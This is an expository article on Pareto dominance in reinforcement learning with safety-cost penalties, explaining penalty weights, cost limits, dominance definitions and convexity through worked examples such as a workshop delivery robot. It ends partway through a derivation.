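# Pareto dominance and dominated local optima in reinforcement learning with safety penalties

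## Task reward, safety cost and penalty weight

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Some actions may do harm, so designers often measure the harm as a cost, multiply it by a number called the penalty weight, and subtract the result from the reward during training. Each behaviour the agent might learn then has two scores, one for how well it does the task and one for how much harm it causes. One behaviour *Pareto-dominates* another if it is no worse on either score and better on at least one. Training with a penalty sometimes produces a behaviour that is dominated by another the same agent could have learned. The designer could then have had more reward without more harm, or less harm without less reward, but nothing in the training run shows this.

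### States, policies and returns

An agent and its environment interact in steps. At each step, the environment is in a state, s. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening lesson of an online course in reinforcement learning, defines a state as a complete description of the world at that moment. A robot with one camera sees only part of the state, called an observation, but the usual notation ignores the difference. The agent takes an action, a. The environment then moves to a new state, possibly with an element of chance, and produces a numerical reward, r.

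A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action, while a stochastic policy spreads it over several. Today a neural network usually computes these probabilities, and its parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts, determine the policy.

One run through the environment is a trajectory, or episode, and the total reward along it is the return. For a task of fixed length, the return can be a plain sum. For a task without a fixed end, designers usually discount, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 that is a hundred steps away counts for about 3.7, and an endless stream of 1 per step adds up to 100. OpenAI justifies discounting intuitively (cash now is better than cash later) and mathematically (an infinite sum may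 not converge). It also notes that many algorithms are set up to maximize the undiscounted return but use a discount factor when estimating how good a state is. Comparing two published scores therefore requires checking whether each one is discounted.

Since the policy and the environment both involve chance, a policy's return varies from run to run. The expected return of a policy π, written J(π), is the average return over all possible trajectories, each weighted by its probability under π. The standard problem of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest J(π).

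Policy-gradient methods attack this problem by many small steps. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of trajectories, and the algorithm records the states, actions and rewards. From these records it estimates the gradient of J, meaning the direction in which a small change of θ would raise the expected return fastest:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]

Here R(τ) is the return of trajectory τ, and ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the direction in parameter space that makes the action taken at step t more likely. The algorithm then moves θ along the estimated gradient, θ ← θ + α∇J(θ), where α is a small step size, and the agent gathers a new batch with the updated policy. Most versions first subtract a baseline from the return, roughly the average return expected from that state, so that actions that turned out better than average become more likely and the others less likely.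 Ronald Williams published the basic loop in 1992 as REINFORCE. Later algorithms such as TRPO and PPO mainly add limits on how far one update can move the policy.

The gradient gives only the slope at the current policy, so a much better policy some distance away does not affect the step. The records also come from the current policy, so they contain almost no examples of actions it almost never takes.

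### The safety cost

To bring in safety, the designer adds a second number to each step, a cost c. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, contains typical choices. Its environments charge an all-or-nothing cost when the agent hits a solid obstacle, exceeds a speed limit, touches the ground with a restricted limb or leaves the permitted region, and a graded cost when it rises above a set height. Task return and safety cost are then expected totals of the same form:

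J_R(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

J_C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ]

Higher J_R and lower J_C are better. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026), a paper on exploring safely while learning, defines the pair this way and requires c to be nonnegative.

J_C is an average, so it does not show how harm is spread across runs. A safety cost of 4 can mean four units of harm in every run, or four hundred units in one run out of a hundred and none in the rest. Mani and colleagues treat rare runs with a very high safety cost as a separate problem, and also track the harm an agent does during training, which the J_C of the finished policy does not include.

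J_C also covers only the harms that somebody thought to measure. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei discuss the objection that a separate cost function merely moves the problem of specifying good behaviour, since designers can get a cost wrong just as they can a reward. They reply that the techniques for learning rewards from human data can learn costs too. They also conjecture that a cost carries over between tasks better than a reward does. A rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another. That seems right, but a measured cost is still not the same thing as harm. In what follows, "safer" means having a lower J_C, and whether a policy is safer in any wider sense depends on how good the measure is.

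### The penalty weight

With two scores, "the best policy" no longer has an obvious meaning, and a policy-gradient algorithm needs a single number to raise. The penalized objective supplies one:

L_λ(π) = J_R(π) − λJ_C(π)

The penalty weight λ is a non-negative number. Since the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, L_λ is exactly the expected return of an agent whose reward at every step is r − λc. This is most of the reason for the method's popularity: the designer changes one line, the line that computes the reward, and leaves the rest of the training program alone. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper that argues against fixed penalties for hard requirements in deep learning, concede the convenience. A weighted sum fits standard training software, asks nothing of the problem except that it be differentiable, and adds little to the price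 of each step. (Policy-gradient methods do not need even a differentiable cost, because the cost enters only as a recorded number.)

Task reward alone does not discourage harm, so the designer has to do something about it. OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated robot tasks, in 2019 and reported that agents trained without any constraint often ran into the clutter around them in pursuit of reward.

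The penalty weight λ is the amount of task reward subtracted per unit of safety cost. OpenAI illustrates this with a self-driving car that earns money for every completed trip and pays a fine of λ for every collision. If the pay per trip is high enough compared with the fine, reckless driving is profitable. A value of λ is therefore meaningful only relative to the scale of the task reward. If the pay per trip is multiplied by ten, the fine must also be multiplied by ten to keep the same ranking of driving behaviors.

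### Fixed weights and cost limits

The simpler of the two ways to use the weight is to choose λ before training and keep it fixed. But designers usually care about how much harm the finished policy does, which λ does not specify. According to Ray and colleagues, designers cannot tell before running the algorithm which weight will give the level of safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. Ray and colleagues cite earlier experiments that ran into this problem.

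Finding the right penalty weight is slow because each guess requires a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues give an example from outside reinforcement learning, in which a neural network could use at most half of its parameters. A bisection search found an acceptable weight after seven runs, two to bracket the target and five to narrow the range.

The alternative is to set a limit on the cost and let the training program find the weight. The designer picks a number d and asks for the policy with the highest J_R among those with J_C ≤ d. For the car, d is the acceptable rate of collisions. Researchers call an environment with costs of this kind a constrained Markov decision process, and they usually rewrite the problem so that the weight reappears. In the form that *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses, with the symbols adapted,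 it reads:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The inner minimum enforces the limit. If a policy breaks the limit, J_C − d is positive and a large enough λ makes the expression arbitrarily low, so the outer maximization never selects that policy. If a policy keeps within the limit, the minimum is J_R, reached at λ = 0, so the outer maximization compares such policies by task return alone. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reverses the order, first finding the best policy for each weight and then taking the weight at which that best value is lowest.

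In practice the program alternates. It improves the policy for the current λ, measures the cost, and corrects the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

The step size η sets how fast the weight λ moves. Suppose the limit is 1, the current policy has a safety cost of 4, and η = 0.1. Then λ rises by 0.3 each round until the policy's cost changes. Once the cost is below the limit, λ falls. The details vary between methods. For example, SafeDQN, the baseline in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), trains on the reward r − λc, then raises λ at the end of an episode if the agent broke the limit and lowers it otherwise.

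Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed weight is the adaptive method with the step size for λ set to zero. The term λd does not depend on the policy, so between updates to λ, an adaptive program trains its agent on the same L_λ that a fixed-weight program would use. If training on L_λ can go wrong at some value of λ, it can do so whether a person or an update rule set that value.

The choice between a penalty and a constraint depends largely on whether the safety cost represents a preference or a requirement. Ramirez and colleagues argue for constraints only when requirements are non-negotiable, and they accept that penalties may be better when a designer wants to trade one quantity against another.

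### A two-step example

A two-state environment is enough to show what can go wrong. In the first state, the agent chooses between Stay and Enter. Stay ends the episode with reward 0 and cost 0. Enter has no reward or cost and leads to a second state, where the agent chooses either Fast, for reward 10 and cost 4, or Careful, for reward 8 and cost 0. For example, a delivery robot at the door of a busy workshop can wait outside, rush through and bump into people, or go through slowly. The episode has at most two steps, so discounting is unnecessary and γ is 1.

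Two probabilities describe every policy in this environment. Let p be the chance that the agent enters, and q the chance that it acts carefully once inside. It then collects 8 with probability pq, 10 with probability p(1 − q), and nothing otherwise. Only the Fast action has a cost. So

J_R = 8pq + 10p(1 − q) = p(10 − 2q)

J_C = 4p(1 − q)

For example, an agent that flips a fair coin at both points has p = q = 0.5, a task return of 4.5 and a safety cost of 1. The three pure (non-random) policies are Stay (p = 0, so q has no effect), Fast (p = 1, q = 0) and Careful (p = 1, q = 1). Their scores and penalized objectives are as follows.

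| Policy | J_R | J_C | L_λ at λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast | 10 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | −10 |
| Careful | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With no penalty, Fast scores highest. Each unit of λ takes 4 off its score and leaves Careful's unchanged, so the two are equal where 10 − 4λ = 8, at λ = 0.5, and Careful scores higher at every larger weight. Since λ is the reward deducted per unit of safety cost, Fast's 2 extra units of reward outweigh its 4 extra units of cost only when each unit of cost deducts less than half a unit of reward. Above λ = 2.5, Fast also scores below Stay. Careful scores 8 more than Stay at every weight, including those not in the table.

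Suppose a designer who cares a lot about safety sets λ = 5, and the trained agent stays outside and does nothing. Her earlier policy, trained at λ = 0, was Fast, so the safety cost has fallen from 4 to 0 and the task return from 10 to 0. This need not look odd to her, because it fits the trade-off between return and cost that Mani and colleagues describe the choice of λ as producing. She may well conclude that the task cannot be done safely, or that safety in this environment requires giving up 10 units of reward.

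The table also has a third row, Careful, which a designer working with a real robot or language model would not have. Careful has the same safety cost as Stay and a task return of 8, and at λ = 5 it has the highest penalized objective of any policy in this environment, including stochastic ones. If training at λ = 5 returns Stay, does safety require giving up task return, or did training fail?

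## When one policy dominates another

The question about Stay has a definite answer, but finding it requires exact definitions, because people use "dominance" for several relations that treat ties differently.

Let A and B be two policies with known scores. A *weakly dominates* B if J_R(A) ≥ J_R(B) and J_C(A) ≤ J_C(B), so two policies with identical scores weakly dominate each other. A *dominates* B if A weakly dominates B and at least one of the inequalities is strict. A *strictly dominates* B if both are strict, meaning that A has more task return and less safety cost. Some authors write "strictly dominates" for plain dominance. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), a survey of learning with several rewards, takes plain dominance as the standard relation and defines it for scores where higher is always better. To fit a safety cost to that definition,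 replace J_C with −J_C.

In the workshop example, Careful scores (8, 0), with task return first and safety cost second, and Stay scores (0, 0). Careful dominates Stay, but not strictly, because their costs are equal. Nothing strictly dominates Stay, since a cost cannot fall below 0. Careful does strictly dominate the agent that flips a coin at both points, which scores (4.5, 1). Fast scores (10, 4), which is better than Careful on task return but worse on safety cost, so neither dominates the other and the two are *incomparable*. Fast and Stay are incomparable for the same reason.

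Being incomparable is different from being equally good. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) study agents that learn from human comparisons. They let the human judge say either that two options are equivalent or that they conflict, as speed and safety can in autonomous driving. If two policies have the same scores, raising the task return of one by 0.1 makes it dominate the other. Careful and Fast, however, remain incomparable if Careful's task return rises from 8 to 8.1.

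In this example, only the policies with p = 1, where the robot always enters, are Pareto-optimal. If p is below 1, the robot sometimes stays at the door. Another policy can always enter and keep the safety cost the same by acting carefully inside more often. Its task return is higher by 8(1 − p), so it dominates the first policy. The Pareto front is the line from Careful's (8, 0) to Fast's (10, 4).

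Comparisons of real agents need a margin, since a difference of 0.001 is too small to matter. Let m_R and m_C be the margins for J_R and J_C. A dominates B *up to a margin* if J_R(A) ≥ J_R(B) − m_R and J_C(A) ≤ J_C(B) + m_C, and A is better on at least one score by more than that score's margin. Without the last condition, two policies scoring (10, 4) and (9.9, 3.9) would dominate each other at margins of 0.2.

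Margins have a price. Suppose three successive versions of an agent score (8, 3.2), (9, 3.6) and (10, 4), and both margins are 0.5. Each new version dominates the previous one up to a margin, yet the last does not dominate the first, because its safety cost is 0.8 higher. A team that compares each release only with the one before can let harm creep up indefinitely. The choice of margin also matters a great deal. With a reward margin of 2 and a cost margin of 0, Careful dominates Fast, and with a reward margin of 0 and a cost margin of 4, Fast dominates Careful. A tester who picks the margins after seeing the scores can get either answer. (Noise in the measured scores is a further reason for margins, and belongs with the statistics of testing.)

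Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, analyse a related quantity, the Pareto suboptimality gap. It is roughly the smallest amount that must be added to each of a policy's scores so that no other policy strictly dominates it. Careful leads the coin-flipping agent by 3.5 on task return and by 1 on safety cost, so the agent's gap is 1, the smaller of the two leads. Stay has a gap of 0, which Qiu and colleagues prove is equivalent to *weak* Pareto optimality, meaning that no policy is strictly better on every score. Any policy with no safety cost passes that test, including Stay, which earns 8 less than it could. The gap is therefore a poor tool for finding agents that are safe only because they do nothing.

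### Dominance and the penalty weight

Although these definitions don't involve λ, dominance can also be expressed in terms of the penalized objective. A dominates B exactly when their score pairs differ and L_λ(A) ≥ L_λ(B) for every λ ≥ 0.

To prove this, write the reward gap as g = J_R(A) − J_R(B) and the cost gap as h = J_C(B) − J_C(A), so that a positive number favours A in both cases. Then

L_λ(A) − L_λ(B) = g + λh

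If A dominates B, neither gap is negative, so the difference is at least 0 for all λ ≥ 0. Conversely, suppose the difference is at least 0 for all λ ≥ 0. Setting λ = 0 gives g ≥ 0. If h were negative, any λ larger than g/|h| would make the difference negative, so h ≥ 0 too. Since the score pairs differ, at least one gap is positive, and A dominates B.

For Careful against Stay, g = 8 and h = 0, so Careful leads by 8 at every λ. For Fast against Careful, g = 2 and h = −4, so the two cross at λ = 0.5. Any two incomparable policies have a crossing point like this, where the exchange rate between reward and harm makes them equal. A comparison at one weight therefore cannot establish dominance. For example, Careful beats Fast at λ = 1 but does not dominate it, because Fast is ahead when λ is below 0.5.

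A tester can check whether a policy trained at λ = 5 dominates one trained at λ = 0, or one from a different algorithm, without deciding how heavily to weigh collisions against reward. Rescaling the reward changes the λ she needs, but not which policies dominate which.

The result also covers people who do not trade one score for the other at a fixed rate. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, assume only that a user's utility, the value she attaches to a pair of scores, rises whenever one score improves and the other does not get worse. Every such user prefers a policy to one that it dominates. So if A is at least as good as B at every penalty weight, and their scores differ, all these users prefer A, including those whose tolerance for harm falls as harm accumulates.

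### When training returns a dominated policy

If λ > 0 and A maximizes L_λ over the whole policy class, then no policy in the class dominates A. If some policy B did, its reward gap and cost gap over A would both be at least 0, and at least one would be positive. L_λ(B) would then be higher than L_λ(A), so A would not maximize L_λ.

The condition λ > 0 matters because of ties. Qiu and colleagues give an example with five actions and two rewards, in which one action pays 0.8 and 0.2 and another pays 0.8 and 0.7. Someone who maximizes the first reward alone may end up with either, although the second action dominates the first. In the same way, a maximum of L_λ at λ = 0 has the highest task return, but another policy may match that return at a lower safety cost. Only weak Pareto optimality is certain. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) overlooks this when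 it allows weights of 0 and still promises a Pareto-optimal solution, which is true if the maximum is unique but not in general. (Fast is the only maximum at λ = 0 in the workshop, so it is Pareto-optimal.)

A cost limit can cause the same problem. If Careful's task return were 10 instead of 8 and the limit on the safety cost were 4, Fast would meet the limit and have the highest possible task return, but Careful would still dominate it by achieving the same return at a lower safety cost.

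Careful dominates Stay, so Stay does not maximize L_λ at the designer's λ = 5 or at any other positive weight. Reducing the safety cost from 4 to 0 requires giving up 2 units of task return, from Fast's 10 to Careful's 8. The designer's agent learned Stay and gave up 10 units, 8 more than necessary, because training failed.

If B dominates the trained policy A, the two gaps also give a minimum for how far A falls short of the best possible L_λ. This minimum is g + λh, where g and h are now B's reward gap and cost gap over A. At λ = 5, it is 8 + 5 × 0 = 8 for Stay and 3.5 + 5 × 1 = 8.5 for the coin-flipping agent. The actual shortfall may be larger, because the class may contain a policy that does even better than B at that weight.

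A dominated result at a positive weight proves that training fell short, but training can also fall short and return an undominated policy. Fast is Pareto-optimal, yet at λ = 5 its penalized objective is −10, which is 18 below Careful's and the lowest of any policy in the example. A training run that returned Fast at λ = 5 would have failed badly, and a check for dominance would not detect the failure.

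### Mixtures and the policy class

Sometimes no single policy dominates a given policy, but a random mixture of several policies does. Suppose the robot has a third way through the workshop, Brisk, with task return 8.2 and safety cost 2. Careful does not dominate Brisk because its return is only 8, and Fast does not because its safety cost is 4. Yet at every weight λ, at least one of them has a higher penalized objective than Brisk's 8.2 − 2λ. Careful's 8 is higher when λ is above 0.1, and Fast's 10 − 4λ is higher when λ is below 0.9. If the robot chooses at random at the start of each episode, taking Fast with probability 0.3 and Careful with probability 0.7, its expected return is 8.6 and its expected safety cost is 1.2, so this mixture strictly dominates Brisk.

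Suppose that at every weighting of task return and safety cost, including those that put all the weight on one of them, some policy in a finite set beats a policy B. Then some mixture of the policies in that set strictly dominates B.

The proof represents each policy in the set as a point whose coordinates are its reward gap and its cost gap over B. Mixtures of the policies fill the segment or polygon that these points span. If any mixture has two positive coordinates, it strictly dominates B. If none does, the segment or polygon lies outside the quadrant where both coordinates are positive, so a straight line separates it from that quadrant. Because the whole quadrant is on one side of the line, the line corresponds to a weighting with no negative weight. At that weighting, no policy in the set beats B, which contradicts the assumption.

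A test for *strict* dominance must include the extreme weightings. Careful scores higher than Stay at every finite λ, but the two tie when all the weight is on safety cost, so Careful does not strictly dominate Stay, and neither does any other policy.

Whether a mixture is a fair comparison depends on which policies are in the class. Whether A dominates B does not depend on what other policies exist, but a policy is Pareto-optimal only relative to a class, when no policy in that class dominates it. Brisk is Pareto-optimal among deterministic policies but not among stochastic ones, and even Stay would be Pareto-optimal in a class containing only Stay and Fast. Enlarging the class can add a policy that dominates a previously undominated one, but it cannot make a dominated policy undominated.

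When there are several scores, a stochastic policy can be better than every deterministic one, which never happens with a single score in an ordinary, fully observed environment (Dornheim, 2022, *gTLO*; *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*). But randomness is not always acceptable. In the guide's example, patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine.

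To judge whether training failed, we should compare the trained policy only with policies that the trained network could have represented. If the robot's camera cannot see round a corner, a policy that slows down for people behind the corner may dominate the trained one, but this is a reason to use a better camera, not evidence that training failed.

Neural networks usually compute action probabilities with a softmax, a formula that keeps every probability above 0, so in the workshop p can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it. For each such policy there is another with a slightly higher p, the same safety cost and a slightly higher task return. Every policy in the class is therefore dominated, so none is Pareto-optimal. Qiu and colleagues prove that in a finite environment every policy that is not Pareto-optimal is dominated by one that is, but their proof assumes that the class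 includes all stochastic policies or all deterministic ones. Using a margin removes the problem in practice. For example, the policy with p = q = 0.99 scores about (7.94, 0.04), and Careful does not dominate it at margins of 0.1.

### Start states

J_R and J_C are averages over the states in which an episode can begin. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this is one of several choices. A tester can also compare two policies from one fixed start state or from all states at once. In the all-states comparison, A dominates B if it is no worse on every score from every state and better on at least one score from at least one state. According to Lu and colleagues, earlier papers did not carefully distinguish these notions. For instance, *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (2017) defines dominance over all states, while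 Qiu and colleagues fix a single start state.

The choice can change whether one policy dominates another. Lu and colleagues use an environment with two states, s₀ and s₁, two actions, and two rewards to maximize. Whatever the agent does, it stays in its current state with probability 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.5. In s₀, the first action gives rewards of (1, 5) and the second gives (5, 1). In s₁, the first gives (10, 1) and the second gives (5, 2). A policy called Even chooses each action with probability 0.5 in both states. Policy X takes the first action with probability 0.65 in s₀ and always takes it in s₁. Policy Y takes the first action with probability 0.7 in s₀ and 0.6 in s₁. The expected returns of the three policies are as follows.

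| Policy | From s₀ | From s₁ | Even chance of either start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | (8.25, 5.25) | (12.75, 3.75) | (10.5, 4.5) |
| X | (8.6, 5.9) | (16.2, 3.3) | (12.4, 4.6) |
| Y | (7.3, 6.4) | (13.1, 4.0) | (10.2, 5.2) |

X strictly dominates Even from s₀ and also on average over the starting states. The average does not show that X has a lower second return than Even in episodes that begin in s₁. Y strictly dominates Even from s₁. No policy dominates Even from both states, so Even is Pareto-optimal under the all-states notion of dominance.

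Discounting causes this difference. A change to the agent's behaviour in s₀ counts in full for an episode that begins in s₀ but for less in one that begins in s₁, so a change that helps from one state can hurt from the other. Lu and colleagues prove that the difference disappears as the discount factor approaches 1. They also prove that if the agent keeps returning to every state, a policy that is Pareto-optimal from one start state is Pareto-optimal from all of them, and on any average over them. The all-states notion accepts all of those policies and sometimes others as well.

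Comparing policies across all states can be badly misleading when judging a trained agent. For example, a workshop robot might always stay at the door but choose Fast if it were ever inside. A policy that dominated the robot's in both states would have to earn 10 from inside, which only Fast does, and have no safety cost from the door, which with Fast inside means never entering. Only the robot's own policy does both, so it is Pareto-optimal over all states because of an action it never takes, even though entering and choosing Careful would earn 8 more from the door at the same safety cost. Comparing scores only from the start states the agent actually faces avoids this problem.

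### Averages and single episodes

Because J_C is an average, a policy with rare but very bad runs can dominate a steadier one. Suppose A and B both have a task return of 8. B has a safety cost of 4 in every run, while A has a cost of 390 in one run out of a hundred and 0 in the rest, which averages 3.9. A dominates B, yet a workshop that can absorb 10 units of harm in a run, but not 390, should choose B.

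Hayes and colleagues distinguish two ways of applying a user's utility function. The user can apply it to the average scores (scalarised expected returns) or to the outcome of each episode before averaging (expected scalarised returns). They give the example of a power plant. If regulators cap its emissions for the year, the average matters and daily variation does not, but if they fine it for every day above some level, each day's emissions matter separately.

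Taking the utility of the average scores and averaging the utility of each outcome can rank two options differently, even when one option dominates the other on average. In an example from Hayes and colleagues with two scores to maximize, one lottery gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability, for an average of (3, 3). Another gives (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1, for an average of (1.9, 2.9), which is worse on both scores. If a user's utility is the sum of the squared scores, she gets 18 from the first average and 12.02 from the second. But if she averages the utility of each outcome, she gets 19 from the first lottery and 19.4 from the second, so she prefers the second.

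A stricter relation avoids such reversals when there is a single score. One distribution of returns has *first-order stochastic dominance* over another if, for every threshold z, its chance of a return above z is at least as high. Its average is then at least as high, but a higher average does not imply stochastic dominance. For costs, the chance of exceeding each threshold must instead be at least as low. Neither A nor B in the workshop dominates the other in this sense, because A is less likely than B to have any cost (1% against 100%) but more likely to have a cost above 4 (1% against 0%). Hayes and colleagues extend the idea to several scores for users who care about single episodes.

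Dornheim notes that a weighted sum gives the same result whether one averages before or after taking it. The penalized objective L_λ is therefore the same for any two policies with the same J_R and J_C, however their harm is spread. A designer who cares about bad runs can change the cost. If the cost of an episode is 1 when its total harm exceeds 10 and 0 otherwise, J_C becomes the probability of a bad run, though the agent then needs the running total as part of its state. With that cost, J_C is 0.01 for A and 0 for B, and B dominates A.

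### Measured cost and real harm

Suppose the robot counts its bumps with a sensor on its front. A policy called Reverse drives through the workshop backwards at speed. It earns 10 and does 6 units of harm, but the sensor registers none of it. Reverse therefore scores (10, 0) on the sensor's count and dominates Fast, Careful and Stay, so training that works perfectly using this count will return Reverse at every positive λ. Its score on real harm is (10, 6), and Fast dominates it with (10, 4).

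The guarantee for a maximum of L_λ therefore applies to the measured cost J_C, not to the real harm. If the sensor misses the same fraction of the harm under every policy, and that fraction is less than one, J_C is the real harm times a constant, and both measures give the same dominance relations. A fraction that varies between policies is a problem, because training then favours those under which the sensor misses most.

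### Adding more scores

One response is to measure more things, such as harm to each kind of bystander, energy use and time. Each addition makes dominance rarer, because a policy must also be no worse on the new score. An extra score can break a dominance relation, but it can create one only between policies that tied on every earlier score. If a separate fair coin flip determined which of two policies was better on each score, one of them would dominate with probability 1/2 for two scores, 1/16 for five and 1/512 for ten. Real scores tend to move together, so the probability usually falls more slowly than this.

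Adding even one score can make a dominated policy no longer dominated. If the workshop designer adds battery use as a third score, Careful no longer dominates Stay, because Stay uses less battery. That is correct if she cares about battery use. But someone who wants to defend a failed training run can almost always find a score on which the result looks good, so she should choose the scores before looking at the results.

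At the far end of this process, dominance disappears altogether. In Leike (2016), *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis, the agent does not know which environment it is in, and its expected return in each possible environment counts as a separate score. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* had shown that a policy that maximizes a weighted average of these returns is Pareto-optimal, by the same argument as for L_λ with a positive weight. That looked like a point in such a policy's favour. Leike proves that if the class contains every computable environment, *every* policy is Pareto-optimal, including one that acts at random. (The result for deterministic policies appeared earlier, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015).)

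The proof assumes that some policy B dominates A, then constructs an environment in which A does better. If B dominates A, it must do better than A in some environment, so the two policies must behave differently. There is therefore a first sequence of events after which A is more likely than B to take some action α. The constructed environment reproduces this sequence, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes α and 0 forever if it does anything else. A does better than B there. A short program can run this environment, so it belongs to the class, and B does not dominate A.

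Leike concludes that Pareto optimality is useless as a criterion for such general agents, and adds that much smaller classes of environments already have this problem. But Pareto optimality is still a demanding condition when policies are compared on two scores in one known environment. In the original workshop example, it excludes every policy under which the robot ever stays at the door.

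## What a penalty weight can and cannot select

A policy that maximizes L_λ at a positive weight is Pareto-optimal. A designer who sweeps over weights also relies on the converse, that every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes L_λ at some weight. To check the converse, assume for now that training always finds the maximum, so that the weighted sum is the reason a sweep misses any Pareto-optimal policy.

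Lu and colleagues argue that if the agent may choose its actions at random, the set of achievable score pairs is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The front then has no dents. Many researchers have thought that it does, and that no weight in a weighted sum can reach the parts of the front that lie in a dent. Lu and colleagues find this view in *On the Limitations of Scalarisation for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning of Pareto Fronts* (Vamplew and colleagues, 2008), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers and colleagues, 2013) and in the practical guide to multi-objective learning.

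### Occupancy measures and convexity

The shortest proof looks at how often a policy does each thing in each state. The occupancy measure of a policy π is the discounted frequency with which it visits state s and takes action a there:

x_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. Multiplying each frequency by the reward for that state and action, and adding up, gives back the task return:

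J_R(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ_{s,a} x_π(s, a) r(s, a)

The same sum with c in place of r gives J_C. Both scores are linear in x, so a policy whose occupancy measure is halfway between those of A and B has scores halfway between theirs. We still need to show that such a policy exists.

An agent can be in a state only if the episode began there or the agent moved there from somewhere. If μ(s) is the probability that an episode begins in s, every occupancy measure satisfies the balance equations

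Σ_a x(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′)

Conversely, any non-negative x that satisfies these equations is the occupancy measure of the policy that takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b). This holds because γ is below 1, so the equations determine the frequency of every state once the policy is fixed. Since the equations are linear, the average of two occupancy measures also satisfies them and is therefore the occupancy measure of some policy.

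Averaging action probabilities usually does not produce that policy. In the workshop, suppose policy A always enters and goes fast, scoring (10, 4), while policy B enters half the time and always acts carefully, scoring (4, 0). The midpoint of their scores is (7, 2). Averaging their action probabilities gives p = 0.75 and q = 0.5, which scores (6.75, 1.5). Averaging their visits gives a policy that enters in 75% of episodes and enters and acts carefully in 25%, so q is 1/3, and this policy scores exactly (7, 2). Here q is below 0.5 because B enters less often than A, so its careful actions get less weight in the average.

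Lu and colleagues offer this argument alongside a longer one of their own, and credit the convexity of occupancy measures to Kallenberg, who proved it in 1983. Specialists in constrained decision processes had therefore known about the convexity for decades while multi-objective researchers described the shape as irregular.

Because the set of achievable score pairs is convex, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of the two scores. The policy's score pair lies on the boundary of the set, and through any boundary point of a convex set there is a straight line with the whole set on one side. The slope of that line gives the weight. In general the line may be horizontal or vertical, which puts all the weight on one score. With finitely many states and actions, the set is a polygon, and some positive, finite λ always works.

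### Where weighted sums do miss policies

The older view is right about agents that are not allowed to randomize. The two-state environment of Lu and colleagues, used above to compare start states, shows the gap. Its actions are a₀ and a₁. The two states are equally likely at each next step and the discount factor is 0.5, so the expected discounted reward for an episode starting in s₀ is 1.5 times the reward in s₀ plus 0.5 times the reward in s₁.

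We treat the first of the two rewards as task reward and the second as safety reward, with higher values being better. Defining the cost at each step as 5 minus the safety reward keeps it non-negative and makes J_C equal to 10 minus the safety score. Up to a constant, L_λ is the task return plus λ times the safety score. The four deterministic policies compare as follows.

| Action in s₀ | Action in s₁ | Task return | Safety score | Weights at which it is best |
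|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | a₀ | 12.5 | 2 | 0 to 1 |
| a₀ | a₀ | 6.5 | 8 | 1 to 5 |
| a₀ | a₁ | 4 | 8.5 | 5 and above |
| a₁ | a₁ | 10 | 2.5 | none |

No deterministic policy dominates the one at (10, 2.5), but no weight selects it. It scores higher than (12.5, 2) only when λ is above 5, and higher than (6.5, 8) only when λ is below about 0.64. In the workshop, Brisk is also undominated, and no weight selects it.

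An agent that can randomize could take a₀ with probability 5/12 in s₀ and always take a₀ in s₁. It would then score (10, 4.5), the same task return as (10, 2.5) with 2 more units of safety. The policy that no weight selected is therefore dominated once randomized policies are allowed, so missing it does no harm. The dispute about deterministic policies is also narrower than it looks, since Lu and colleagues note that Vamplew and colleagues had already found a convex set for agents that pick one deterministic policy at random and then follow it.

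Permission to randomize is not always enough, because the proof also needs an agent that can tell its states apart. Suppose the workshop has two halves that look identical to the robot's camera, and the robot has no memory and no clock. Going fast through both halves scores (10, 4) and going carefully through both scores (8, 0). Going fast through one half only scores (8.2, 2), because the robot loses most of the time it gained. The only thing the robot can choose is the probability x of going fast, which must be the same in both halves. Then

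J_R = 8 + 0.4x + 1.6x²

J_C = 4x

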